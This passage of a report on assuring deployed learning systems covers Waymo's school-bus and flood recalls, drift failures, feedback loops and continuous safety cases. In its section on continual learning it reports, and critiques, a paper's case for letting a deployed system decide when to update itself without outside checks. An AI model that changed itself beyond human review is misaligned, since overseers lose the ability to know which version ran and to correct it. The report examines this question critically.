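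Most of the fleet received the release in mid-September. On 22 September, Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case, in which a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued. Engineers identified the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. On 30 October, a company safety committee decided to issue a correction outside the normal release schedule. Waymo validated it and installed it in stages on all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November.

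Correcting the whole fleet therefore took 56 days from the first known case. NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week, so the cars covered roughly 14 million miles between mid-September and the start of the correction. The filing mentions neither a return to the earlier software nor any limit on driving near school buses in the meantime. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating its cars while children were boarding and leaving buses, and the company refused, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025).

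NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) required Waymo to provide the data needed to judge both the fault and the correction. Waymo had to give the software version in every incident and the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. It also had to list every related change since March 2020, and say whether it had withdrawn the earlier software and whether the changed part was interchangeable with earlier versions. With the software versions and encounter counts, investigators could calculate a violation rate per encounter for each version. The published incident counts aren't enough to calculate this rate, and Waymo has said only that its cars handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week.

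Violations continued after the correction. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from the head of NHTSA's defects office to Waymo, cited 19 documented incidents in Austin by 24 November. The district reported a twentieth citation on 1 December. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the district had documented 23 incidents by late January. *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* (CBS News) counts at least four violations after the update. The slower growth suggests the correction helped, although schools were closed for part of that time.

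At least one later violation had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes a Waymo car that correctly stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January. The car prompted a remote employee in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The employee answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus. Testing the corrected software alone would not have exposed this problem, because the car had stopped and the employee made the mistake.

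In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 cars. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said the correction was complete. This is hard to reconcile with the January figures from Austin unless many more incidents followed or NHTSA counts them differently. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that NHTSA will also look for the causes of the later incidents, so it is still unclear how many of them came from the original fault.

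### Waymo and flooded roads

The 2026 flooding recall involved an older weakness and a much faster response. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), again based on Waymo's account, covers software going back to March 2022, so the August release did not cause the weakness. On 20 April 2026, an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross. It slowed but kept going. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters* dates the incident to 21 April and reports that the flood carried the car away and Waymo suspended service in San Antonio.

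According to the filing, Waymo tightened its operating limits on the day of the incident, using weather controls and map changes to keep all 3,791 cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. Engineers could do this quickly because it didn't require training the cars to deal with water, but Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy when it filed the report on 6 May. The filing lists no further case after the restrictions began.

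In early May, a Waymo car stopped at water on an Austin street and blocked traffic while human drivers in the next lane got through, according to FOX 7 Austin. It isn't known whether the new restrictions contributed. A permanent fix would have to distinguish water a car can cross from water it can't, which is harder than avoiding both.

### Failures that drift alarms miss

A drift alarm on camera images would probably have missed the school-bus fault, because the August release changed the software's response to buses while the buses themselves looked the same. Waymo found the fault by tracking how often its cars passed buses, which measured the behaviour directly.

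Ordinary computer monitoring would not help either, because a model can get worse while processor and memory use remain normal (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, 2026).

Averages can also hide a dangerous change in a small group. Suppose one detected person in 200 is sitting down, and the detector's confidence in those people falls by 0.4. The overall average falls by only 0.002, a fifth of its normal daily variation on the invented railway.

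The average confidence score can rise if the detector stops reporting difficult cases. Suppose it normally gives 900 people a score of 0.95 and another 100, who are partly hidden, a score of 0.65, for an average of 0.92. If the detector then misses all 100 partly hidden people, their scores drop out and the average rises to 0.95. An alarm triggered by falling confidence would not go off, even though the detector was missing one person in ten.

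Concept drift occurs when the correct response to the same image changes. For example, if the operator starts storing trolleys beside the track and tells staff to treat them as harmless, the detector's old response to a trolley becomes a false alarm. The safe.trAIn project left concept drift out of consideration for obstacles on its regional train.

A railway can cover some of these gaps by comparing the detector with an independent lidar and staging a few new test encounters every week.

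### When a system changes its own data

The data a system collects in service depend partly on what it does. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026), a conference paper in favour of continual reinforcement learning, gives the example of Lyft, the American ride-hailing company. When Lyft's software assigns a driver to a passenger, the trip moves that driver across the city and changes which matches are possible next.

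On a railway, this effect could be dangerous. Suppose a train sounds its horn whenever it detects someone near the track, and nearly everyone steps back. A model trained on the recordings could learn that people near the track usually move away, and might brake later. If the developer then removed the horn to reduce noise, the prediction would fail, because the horn had made the people move.

Wang and colleagues warn that errors in such predictive models can persist through updates. Like shields, safety restrictions also affect which data the system collects. Waymo's flood restrictions reduce the number of flooded roads its cars record, and a permanent fix may need those recordings.

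Other people adapt too. Atlanta's school district told its bus drivers to take extra care when they saw a Waymo near a stop, according to Blad. If violations in Atlanta then fell, some of the improvement might be due to the bus drivers' extra care, and Waymo's cars could do worse in a city where bus drivers hadn't been given that advice.

Developers can sometimes measure these effects by choosing actions at random and recording the probability of each. If a train sounded its horn for 95% of people and stayed silent for a random 5%, each silent case could count 20 times in an estimate of what would happen without the horn. Random choice is reasonable for testing the wording of a platform announcement, but a safety warning should not be withheld at random, so engineers would have to study the horn's effect on a closed track.

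### Whether a deployed model should go on learning

Behdin and colleagues argue that a system which stops learning at release will get worse as its environment and its users' goals change, as its own actions alter that environment, and as it meets situations that were missing from its training. They object to waiting for people to notice a decline and order retraining, and would rather let the system decide when and how to update.

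The paper's two main commercial examples are persuasive for their own fields. Cursor Tab, which suggests edits to programmers, handles over 400 million requests a day and uses programmers' responses to train a new version every one and a half to two hours. It showed 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted a 28% higher share of them. These figures don't separate the benefit of continued learning from that of the training method. Lyft's system learned from completed matches and brought in over $30 million of extra revenue a year. Lyft first ran experiments alternating between old and new policies.

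In *The Safety-Critical Edge*, a second presentation on certifying AI for trains, Lauthier (2026) takes nearly the opposite view and again recommends a frozen model under strict configuration control. He acknowledges that a changing environment can degrade a frozen model, so he proposes setting limits in advance for detecting drift and for deciding when to recertify the system. The two sides therefore agree that models can degrade, but differ over whether a change should take effect before someone outside the system has checked it.

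Much of the disagreement comes from what each kind of system can measure. Behdin and colleagues limit their case to deployments with a trustworthy reward signal. Cursor records whether a programmer accepted each suggestion, and it receives about 33 million requests in two hours. The invented railway's fleet covers 400 km in that time, so if its detector also changed every two hours, only about one version in five would encounter anyone on the track. The detector might be improving, but nobody could show that from the trains' operating record.

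The feedback would also be lopsided, because staff notice every needless stop but may see no sign of an error when the detector misses someone who steps away in time. A system that learned from staff complaints would therefore be trained much more to avoid stops than to detect people.

Behdin and colleagues are right that a frozen detector can also become unsafe. If its rate of dangerous misses rose by 5% a month, it would be about 80% higher after a year, but the fleet covers only 1.46 million km in that time, far too little to reveal the increase reliably. A railway that follows Lauthier's advice therefore has to keep testing the detector even though its weights stay the same.

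However, their answer to the safety objection is weaker than their case for adaptation. They cite research on safe reinforcement learning and recommend continuous validation with a fallback policy, so that adapting becomes "safer than stagnation". They also advise developers to treat saved models as "evolving rather than versioned", but a safety-critical system needs versions, because engineers must know which weights were running when something went wrong and which ones to restore.

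Their argument does hold for some train functions, such as learning to stop opposite the platform doors. If stations are 2 km apart, the fleet measures its stopping error 2,000 times a day. Train protection still enforces the speed limit, and the doors stay closed if the train stops in the wrong place. Learning in service within fixed limits is reasonable for this function. For the obstacle detector, Lauthier's rule is better until engineers can measure misses and test each change before it takes effect.

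### Safety cases that change with new data

If the system or its surroundings keep changing, the safety case has to change too. Suppose an independent lidar on the invented railway records ten encounters with people or hazardous objects in 10,000 km, where the safety case assumed five. If the assumed rate were right, a count that high would occur only about 3% of the time. If encounters are twice as frequent as assumed, the 1,500 clean encounters that supported the target would now support a limit of two misses per million km, which is twice what the target allows. The release case would then no longer hold, even though the model hasn't changed.

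In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) propose a way to track such changes. Each claim in the safety case carries a machine-readable link to its evidence and, where possible, to a monitor in the running system. If an assumption fails or confidence in a claim drops below a set level, such as 0.95, the software reopens the claim. After an update, it sorts claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. Engineers then decide which evidence to replace first, based on its cost and importance for safety.

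The team built only the part of the method used during design. Its software rewrites sections of the argument when one verification tool's results change, but people still have to link a second tool's results by hand. The team demonstrated it on a scenario in which a robot patrols four points in a nuclear store and checks radiation levels. They have only proposed updating the argument from live monitoring and after system changes, so the paper does not show that the method would catch a bad fine-tuned detector.

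*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) sets out a broader research agenda. It calls for a takeover controller and for written specifications of what each component assumes and what it should deliver. Engineers would issue new versions of these specifications as the model, its training data and the operating evidence changed, which would keep the version history that Behdin and colleagues would give up. The paper recommends this design but does not test it on a vehicle in service.

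Nirujan and colleagues reviewed 44 studies and found many designs and prototypes for monitoring and documenting machine-learning systems, but fewer tests in realistic production or over long periods. Some pipelines can automatically block an update that fails a safety threshold or lacks a record of its origin. Few link what happens in operation to the model's history, the people responsible and the evidence shown to a regulator. The reviewers often disagreed at first about which studies to include, so the exact selection is debatable. For now, a railway could automate record-keeping and alarms, but its engineers and an independent assessor would still have to decide whether the safety case holds after each change.
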